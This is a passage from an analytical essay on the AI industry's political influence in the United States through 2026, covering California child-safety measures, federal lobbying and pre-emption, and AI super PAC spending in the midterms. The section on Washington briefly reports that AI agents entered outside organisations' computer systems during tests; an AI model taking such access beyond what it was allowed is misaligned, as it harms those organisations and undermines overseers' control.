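OpenAI had also tried to settle the rules on children's use of AI chatbots by popular vote. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that co-sponsored it, blamed the technology lobby for the veto in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* and promised to try again.

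A ballot initiative prepared for November 2026 would have introduced new bans on which AI systems children could use. OpenAI prepared a rival initiative that, according to CalMatters (2026), largely reflected existing law. Under both measures, whichever got more yes votes would prevail. Voters would have seen two child-safety measures on the same ballot, and OpenAI could have blocked the new bans by winning more votes for its own.

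On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) says that it wrote the joint text, which required companies to estimate users' ages and to prevent chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them. The text also banned advertising aimed at children. Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* also lists independent audits, with reports to the attorney general. OpenAI had agreed to considerably more than it first proposed, presumably because it might have lost to Common Sense Media's stricter measure.

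In return, OpenAI might have got rules that were difficult to change. Later amendments would have needed a two-thirds vote in the legislature, which a critic told LAist would make it hard to strengthen the rules as the technology changed. Proposition 22 had protected the ride-hailing companies in a similar way, with an even higher threshold. More than two dozen organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure and leave the matter to legislators. According to Decrypt, they objected in a letter that the measure defined harm too narrowly and restricted families' ability to bring claims.

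The backers shelved the measure, and California instead passed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Operators of companion chatbots must assess risks to children every year and commission independent child-safety audits, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. In some cases they must also tell parents when a child has threatened self-harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the law on the day Newsom signed it.

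The January agreement may have made that support easier, since OpenAI had already accepted audits in it. But by September the company also faced the Raine family's lawsuit, and Raine's mother was campaigning publicly for the bill. Opposing a law named after her son would have been awkward for OpenAI, regardless of what it had agreed with Common Sense Media.

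## Washington and the AI incidents of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the leading AI developers were pursuing a single federal law, mostly through lobbying that few voters noticed. That summer, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered the computer systems of outside organisations during tests. Attention to AI safety rose within weeks, while the firms, the president and Congress stayed the same. These events allow something close to the comparison Culpepper's theory calls for, at least until voters elected a new Congress in November.

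### The quiet channels

Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI early in 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

The two specialised developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, started lobbying late but caught up quickly. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, both records at the time. Their combined spending rose by 23% in the second quarter, to $3.17 million according to Quartz (2026), and by about another 15% in the third, when the incidents became public. Growth began before the incidents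 and slowed a little afterwards. Over nine months the two companies spent about $9.4 million, less than 5% of what the campaign for Proposition 22 cost in California.

These figures are rough. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put third-quarter lobbying spending by Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings total $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

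The filings reveal even less about what the money was for. cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* cites a $60,000 payment by Microsoft to one lobbying firm in late 2024. A single entry covered AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance, so nobody outside could tell how much of the work concerned AI. Companies also don't have to disclose which side they took. Anthropic's third-quarter filing lists AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), but the listing doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted them stronger or weaker.

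Interviews can fill part of this gap. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in early 2024 with academics, think-tank staff, and current and former congressional aides. They excluded anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

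Experts raised agenda-setting in 15 interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned control of information about AI systems. Only four considered donations and gifts important at the time. This matches Culpepper's view that lobbying capacity and deference matter more than campaign money, although the interviews took place before AI companies spent heavily on elections.

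One former congressional aide said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds". The aide compared it to arguing with the military over statistics that the military produces and knows better. Another expert thought an apparent industry consensus was the biggest influence, because governments often defer to it. If so, the public disagreements between Anthropic and the trade associations over state laws may have harmed business more than any single defeat.

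Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, that is, used its influence to produce rules against the public interest. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules designed to keep out competitors. Their answers are informed opinions about what firms were doing, and the number of experts who mentioned a method does not measure how well it worked.

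Written comments to federal agencies leave a better record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that firms capture agencies through comments alone.

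However, a citation count may miss the information that makes firms influential. A developer can, without citing anything, tell an agency how its unreleased model performed in a test, and no university can check the claim. The study also measures only what people sent to agencies, not what agencies did with it.

### Overriding the states

Pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws, is normally a matter for lawyers. It first became a serious prospect for AI in 2025, when Republicans' huge budget bill included a clause to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill that May by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there.

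Until then this was almost purely quiet politics, but the people who stood to lose held public office. Forty state attorneys general objected, and in June so did seventeen Republican governors. They could say that Congress was about to stop states from protecting children from AI for a decade, which required no explanation of constitutional law. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions but abandoned it a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

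That margin exaggerates the opposition. Once the clause had clearly failed, its supporters had no reason to defend it, and its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. The clause was also probably never salient in Culpepper's sense, since few Americans can have planned to base their vote on it. Schattschneider's street fight describes the episode better, because the losing side brought in bystanders, including governors whom Republican senators could not easily ignore.

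A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later in 2025. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". But only Congress can pre-empt state law, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). Adam Thierer, an analyst, told Roll Call that critics had objected to the failed moratorium because it would have overridden state laws without federal rules to replace them.

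Later proposals offered more in return and took less from the states.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What came with it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | No safety duties for developers | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Power to regulate how companies develop AI | Proposals on children, electricity costs and free speech | Not law |
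| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws on how companies build models, for three years | Audits every six months, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | National rules on the same subjects | In committee |
| Rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | More incident reporting, and duties concerning AI that helps build new AI | Unfinished |

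The March framework left states free to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers, and to decide where data centres go. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) adds that the framework would have stopped states from penalising developers for what other people do with their products. The administration exempted the subjects voters knew best and kept the provisions most valuable to developers.

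Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the June draft in the House. It ran to 269 pages, and its safety duties and limits on states would both have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. Liz Shuler, the president of the main union federation, said any attempt to tie the states' hands was unacceptable.

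Supporters of stricter rules for frontier models disagreed about whether to give up state powers in exchange for federal safety rules. In October 2025 Dean Ball and another analyst, Anton Leicht, urged them to accept broad pre-emption soon in return for such rules. Leicht expected that as AI became more prominent, worries about children and jobs would draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* replied that voters' concern put safety advocates in a strong position, and that they should give up state powers only on the subjects a federal law would cover. The FRONTIER Act offered roughly that exchange nine months later.

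The terms attached to pre-emption were already getting stricter before the summer incidents, since the June draft contained audits and heavy fines. California and New York had passed their own laws by then, and any federal bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. These facts explain the better offer at least as well as a sudden rise in public attention does.

The administration also tried to weaken state laws without Congress, but slowly. In May 2026 the Commerce Department still had not produced the list of onerous laws that Trump's order had given it 90 days to prepare, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that existing federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends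 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although Colorado's legislators had doubts about the original law ever since they passed it in 2024.

In November Trahan changed the terms of the FRONTIER Act. Her version would set a federal minimum and let states keep any law that protects people better. The June draft would have given developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, whereas New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If the federal rule replaced state rules, developers would have 15 days everywhere. Under Trahan's version, the 72-hour deadline would survive in those two states, and a company would probably follow it nationwide to avoid running two systems. Developers would then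 get little of the relief they wanted from pre-emption. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may proceed without him.

### The response to the incidents

The least binding response came from the White House. On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord there that promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding". No court can enforce it, so it resembles the voluntary codes that prevented legislation on Dutch takeover defences, except that the companies signed it in front of cameras. It also promised less on outside audits than Illinois had already made compulsory.

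Congressional inquiries can force companies to hand over documents and testify, but they can't impose new duties. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened one into OpenAI in September. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised many more inquiries, but they have not settled who will run them. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

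The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy. The companies have to answer, and the commission could later sue them under existing law. But Axios reported in September that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July incident, so public reaction to that incident can't have been the original cause.

By early December Congress had passed no law in response. A House committee approved the research and technology bills from the Great American AI Act in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). The Act's original draft would have had to go through as many as eight committees. Trump issued an executive order that renamed AI "superintelligence". The Commerce Department did issue a binding rule in November, but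 it concerned Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres and followed weeks of headlines about Nvidia's sales.

The government's toughest action against developers came before the incidents. In June the administration made Anthropic restrict access to its newest models because of cybersecurity concerns, and reportedly asked OpenAI to delay one of its models. The administration later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, according to Kommersant (2026). The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos reports that Gregory Allen, a former adviser at a Washington think tank, said even written policy now took the form of letters to one company.

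This is hard to fit into the theory, because officials imposed a costly restriction on a large firm when few voters were demanding one, and after a summer of alarming news they accepted promises. National security may differ from takeover law because the government has a direct interest in the outcome and has its own experts, as the European officials did when they sent back the standards committee's drafts. A letter is also easy to withdraw, and the company can negotiate over it without any public procedure.

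Amba Kak, a former FTC adviser, co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She said in July that the companies had clearly lost on pre-emption but that their lobbying had otherwise kept regulation from changing much. Trump's administration had favoured light rules from the start, however, so lobbyists may have needed only to encourage it.

It is too early to conclude that public attention achieved nothing. Congress took 22 months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, and fewer than five months have passed since the July incident. Democrats will have new majorities in Congress, but their 56 Senate seats will be four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump can veto anything that passes. Some Republicans would have to support a law, or a good part of the industry would have to ask them to.

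### Firms that asked for rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for slower AI development. He proposed that developers coordinate on pace and that governments cooperate internationally, and he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI promised to do the same.

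Firms that gain from public inattention should not want to publicize the dangers of their own products. One answer is that by September the incidents had already drawn public attention, and a company that expects new rules has good reason to help write them. This explains OpenAI's behavior better than Anthropic's. In March 2025 OpenAI had proposed relief from regulation in return for working with the government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), so its position changed as attention grew. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 a year before the incidents, when most voters had never heard of the bill.

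The simplest explanation is that some executives believe what they say. A developer that fears an accident may still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose that if one of two developers delays a model alone, it loses sales worth 3 to its rival, and if both delay, each loses 1. An accident at either company would hurt both, and each delay reduces the expected damage to each of them by 1. A developer that delays alone is then 2 worse off overall, but if both delay, each is 1 better off. Both should therefore want a rule that binds them equally, and neither should delay without it. This holds even if the executives don't care about the public, and those who do have a stronger reason to ask for the rule.

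The aide who talked about technical weeds gave Wei and colleagues a less flattering explanation, that large companies may want rules that make their existing practices compulsory for competitors, as the state laws partly did. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more generally that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies already leading it. Ball doubts that entrenchment is the usual aim, observing that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. The thresholds in the American bills also exempt most small competitors from the heaviest duties. But Wei's experts dismissed the idea partly because developers had yet to build successful businesses, which is no longer true.

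For OpenAI the word "national" may have mattered as much as "mandatory", since a federal law could replace the state ones.

Coordination on the pace of development is similarly ambiguous. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so developers that sincerely wanted to slow down together would need an exemption. OpenAI's lobbying filing for the third quarter lists antitrust protection for companies that share information. Developers that wanted to spend less on an expensive race could ask for the same thing.

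Public statements can't separate these motives, and lobbying filings don't record which positions companies took. The changes companies request in private while a bill is being drafted would be better evidence. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many firms that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Those reports date from 2024 or earlier, and comparable documents on the FRONTIER Act would be more useful.

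The argument over the floor could also help. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said that pre-emption was not an end in itself and that the industry wanted one consistent national standard. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC suggested that Congress could provide one by finding the strongest protections any state has adopted and matching them nationally. Companies that object only to the differences between state laws should have little trouble accepting this approach.

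## AI money and data centres in the 2026 midterm elections

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, after a summer of alarming news about AI agents. By then AI companies, executives and investors had financed two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but are barred from coordinating with candidates. Most voters worried about AI, but far fewer chose a candidate because of it.

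### Worrying about AI and voting on it

In early October, 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% for illegal immigration, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Sixty-two percent thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, about the same share as in August 2025, so the summer's incidents seem to have changed few minds on that question.

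Poll answers about voting depend heavily on how the question is asked. Gallup (2026) asks people to name the country's most important problem. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) record which issue people chose from a list. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), voters rated sixteen issues separately.

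| Poll, 2026 | Question | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July | Most important problem facing the country | Under 0.5%, for all answers about advances in technology |
| Puck, July | Most important issue facing the country | 2% first, 4% first or second |
| Navigator Research, May | Issue Congress should make a top priority (likely voters in battleground districts) | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, October | Whether AI is very important to their vote | 44% |

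These results are compatible, because people who rate each issue separately can call all of them very important. AI came eleventh in Pew's list, and the economy came first with 84%.

The election-day polls also asked voters to rate how much issues mattered to them. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% a "major" factor. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) puts the share for AI itself at about a quarter, citing the Associated Press's poll. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* adds NBC's two shares together and applies the 56% to "AI and data centers". If the question named both, the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking of data-centre construction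 and how many of the dangers of AI. The polls may not be independent either, since NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) notes that one firm, SSRS, surveyed voters for several news outlets.

The legislator in the earlier example has a 2-point lead, and 70% of the people who vote on the rule vote against her. If they make up 2% of the electorate, as in Puck's poll, she loses 0.8 points and keeps her seat. If they make up 23%, she loses 9.2 points and her seat. The larger loss is almost certainly an overestimate. More than half of voters also called government corruption crucial, and nearly as many the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Someone who preferred the Democrat on all of these issues would have voted the same way even if AI had not been one of them.

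Politicians also have to guess what voters will do. Only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in April for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. The election may have changed that expectation more than the number of people who vote on AI.

### Two networks and their accounts

The political network Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network wants a single light federal framework for AI to replace state laws. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission, and it has a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors.

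Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. It, too, combines super PACs with a nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) later put the company's share at half of $80 million. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that millions more came from undisclosed donors. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the groups.

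WYSU (2026) describes the contest as partly a commercial rivalry, since both companies were planning to sell shares to the public. The industry was divided, so in this election, as in Illinois, a politician who wanted stricter rules could find rich allies within it.

Published totals for Leading the Future vary by more than a factor of two. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in that year's filings. Much of the difference is probably pledges and money that went to the nonprofit. In April the group announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), while a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes $140 million as "committed". Donors can withdraw commitments, and Brockman later backed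 out of giving a second $25 million.

Transfers can also inflate the totals. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the main committee gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026. If Think Big then spends its $10 million on advertisements, anyone who adds up both committees' payments will count the same money twice, for a total of $20 million.

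| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

According to NDTV Profit, the two networks together spent about $117 million, compared with $166 million for the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and more than $445 million for Elon Musk.

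### Why 41 wins out of 48 prove little

Leading the Future won about 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates in safe seats, of whom 39 win, and eight in close races, of whom two win. It can advertise 41 wins out of 48 even though it lost six of the eight close races.

The network lost its biggest bets, including Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, each of whom it backed with more than $500,000. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. That is hard to reconcile with the network's 41 wins unless it refers to contested races.

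Money can still matter in a safe seat, because whoever wins the dominant party's primary will usually win in November. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future chose such primaries in Georgia, Iowa and Montana. In one Montana primary, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points to an opponent backed by $877,000 of advertising from Leading the Future's network. But some of the candidates the network supported were already favourites, and President Trump had endorsed two of the three in that round. Money also failed in some primaries. Guardrails Alliance (2026), a super PAC that opposes the industry, lists $1.43 million of AI money for Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost in Illinois.

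Both networks largely stayed out of close contests in the autumn. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports the Intercept's analysis of filings, which found that the networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept article, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), links the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future's explanation, however, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, is that primaries were a better place to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. A general election also costs more to influence, so the network might have held back even if voters had liked AI.

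### Advertisements that leave out AI

Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI and referred only to technology investment that would help to "defeat China". Public First's side took a similar approach in an advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, which quoted Trump's praise of her.

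Fairshake had used this method in 2024. The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing* (2026) notes that Fairshake's advertisements never mentioned crypto. Voters hear about a subject they already care about, while the candidate can find out from public filings who paid. The winner may then listen to the donors on an issue that never came up in the campaign, which allows an industry to practise quiet politics even during an election that draws heavy public attention.

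However, a campaign's silence about AI does not prove that it wants to hide something. If only 2% of voters consider AI the most important issue, a competent campaign will talk about something else. Public First talked about other issues even though its position on AI regulation was popular.

Winning candidates also don't always agree with the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the new House members who benefited most from the group's spending, has called for federal guardrails.

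### The primary that Alex Bores lost

AI was a more prominent subject in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination. His proposals included mandatory safety testing and a tax on AI use. In June he lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39% with most votes counted.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* puts his support from AI safety super PACs at more than $19 million. Over $13 million came from a Public First committee, $3.3 million from a committee funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from one linked to AI workers and the AI safety movement. On these figures, Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him.

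But Lasher also had at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Including that money, the two sides were nearly equal, at about $18 million and $19 million. In a safely Democratic district, Lasher also had the advantage of endorsements from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, who was his mentor, and Governor Kathy Hochul, for whom he had been policy director.

Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when the network entered the race in November 2025, and 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by making him better known, but so may his supporters' $19 million, and the two effects can't be separated using the odds alone.

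The result did not give the network a clear ally. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and on election night he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. Voters were choosing between two critics of the industry, so the primary is a poor test of whether they would punish a candidate for siding with it.

The network probably opposed Bores to deter other legislators. In 2024 Fairshake had spent more than $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, partly as a warning to others. Bores's defeat may have frightened some legislators, but it also drew attention to the donors. Brockman withdrew his second $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again.

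### A Senate seat in South Carolina

In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. American Mission and a closely linked new committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on her campaign, much of it in the final weeks. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham got 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

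Andrews had campaigned for stronger online protections for children and for phone-free schools. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Carson concluded from the result that "being pro-data center can't help you".

The national swing makes that conclusion hard to support. Republicans lost across the country, in states with and without AI money. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump, whose tariffs and war with Iran most voters disliked. About nine in ten voters told Associated Press pollsters that the cost of living was a crucial or major factor in their vote. Graham would probably have been in trouble even without any data centres.

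The timing of the money also makes its effect hard to judge. Donors moved in as Graham's seat began to look vulnerable, so her weakness attracted the spending, as often happens with ballot measures. A better test would compare the swing against the network's candidates with the swing against similar Republicans who got none of its money. Even then, the $4.8 million might have gained Graham a point or two, which was not enough to keep her seat.

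### Bills and building sites

People can see and hear a data centre, and they can worry about what its heavy electricity use does to their bills. In Gormley's terms, it is an issue for the hearing room, while testing a model for dangerous capabilities is an issue for the operating room. Local politicians can also refuse a data centre a building permit, but they have little say over how a company trains a model.

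An early warning came from Georgia in November 2025, when Democrats beat two Republicans on the state commission that regulates electricity companies. Georgia Power had raised its charges six times in two years. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reports that data centres were only one cause of higher bills, along with repairs to the grid and protection against storms. Voters may therefore have blamed the industry for more of the increase than it caused.

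*Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (Levy, 2026) reports that by August 2026 local opposition had disrupted the building plans of some of the world's richest companies. In November voters approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, so the total isn't settled.

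About 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed one too, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Local measures, unlike congressional elections, let people reject a data centre without voting against their party, which may be why the industry lost nearly all the local votes but had a more mixed record with candidates.

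These defeats also show a limit to structural power. A company gains little leverage by threatening to build elsewhere if most residents would be glad if it did, even if they expect the data centre to bring in some tax revenue.

The clearest case of a politician changing course is Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. In 2025 he said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and officials shut down the automatic system that was doing so. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only", promised a moratorium and won the election.

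Abbott's reversal is better evidence of voters' influence than his defeat is. He had courted the industry but turned against its building plans before anyone voted, presumably because he feared losing the election. His loss had many possible causes, including inflation. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, thought an earlier and firmer stand would have helped Abbott but, given the size of the defeat, would not claim it could have saved him.

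In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat by beating Jon Husted, whom he had attacked for supporting tax breaks for data centres. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that the subject was an "anchor" around Husted's neck. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, dismissed talk of a data-centre election as "wish-casting" and said people had voted on Trump and the economy. He has an interest in that explanation, but the polls on voters' main concerns support much of it.

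### From data centres to frontier safety

Public anger at data centres does not necessarily lead to a law on testing AI models. Anton Leicht, the analyst who had urged safety advocates to accept a deal on pre-emption, explains why in the essay *Seductive Salience*, arguing that once an aspect of AI draws intense public attention, policy on it becomes volatile and detached from the merits.

He argues that AI affects people through complicated systems, so they can't easily tell what it has caused. If unemployment rises, they may blame AI whether or not it is responsible. Politicians then tie AI to causes they already promote. A critic of large corporations treats it as a problem of corporate greed, while a campaigner for children's safety focuses on chatbots. Support for regulation therefore depends on how the public feels about these older grievances, which can change for reasons unrelated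 to AI.

Leicht accepts that public attention works well for blocking policies, as when a coalition with little else in common defeated the attempt to suspend state AI laws. He also accepts that large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs would need public pressure. But he thinks that frontier safety rules require precision, and that a badly designed rule could be worse than none. He would have specialists from industry and the safety movement settle these rules before the public takes notice.

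Leicht wants regulation, and he defends quiet politics as a way to get it. He acknowledges the objection that this is undemocratic, and answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result. That answer is weaker if voters never learn what their representatives decided, which is common with technical rules. His plan also depends on companies being willing to compromise in private. He concedes that if they spend heavily to stop all regulation, supporters of regulation have good reason to go public.

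Carson takes the opposite view. He told Miller and colleagues that voters' response to AI safety would force politicians in both parties to take a critical stance on technology by 2028. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, likewise expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. CBS News lends this view some support, reporting that people who think AI does more harm than good are also the ones who oppose data centres nearby. Some of the anger may therefore already be about the technology.

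That correlation doesn't show that these voters would reward a politician for a rule on audits or incident reports. It also wasn't clear in July that they trusted either party on AI, as 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither on AI policy.

The winners have so far mostly made promises, because new members of Congress do not take their seats until January 2027. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, a sitting member whom Public First helped through a close primary, promised to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards for AI. Senator Ed Markey spoke of subpoenas for technology executives. Greg Casar, chair of the House progressives, wants protecting jobs and lives "from AI billionaires" to be a top priority. Foushee's statement comes closest to frontier safety. Casar's fits Leicht's prediction that politicians will treat AI as part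 of the causes they already have.

Two of the new House members, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, know the technical questions well. Wiener wrote California's SB 53, Rutinel worked on Colorado's AI law, and both won with Public First's help. They could turn a general dislike of AI into a detailed bill, which most of their colleagues could not do alone. But Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that a bill to regulate AI will need 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents need only 41 to block it, and can seek them among senators who have never had to discuss AI in a campaign.
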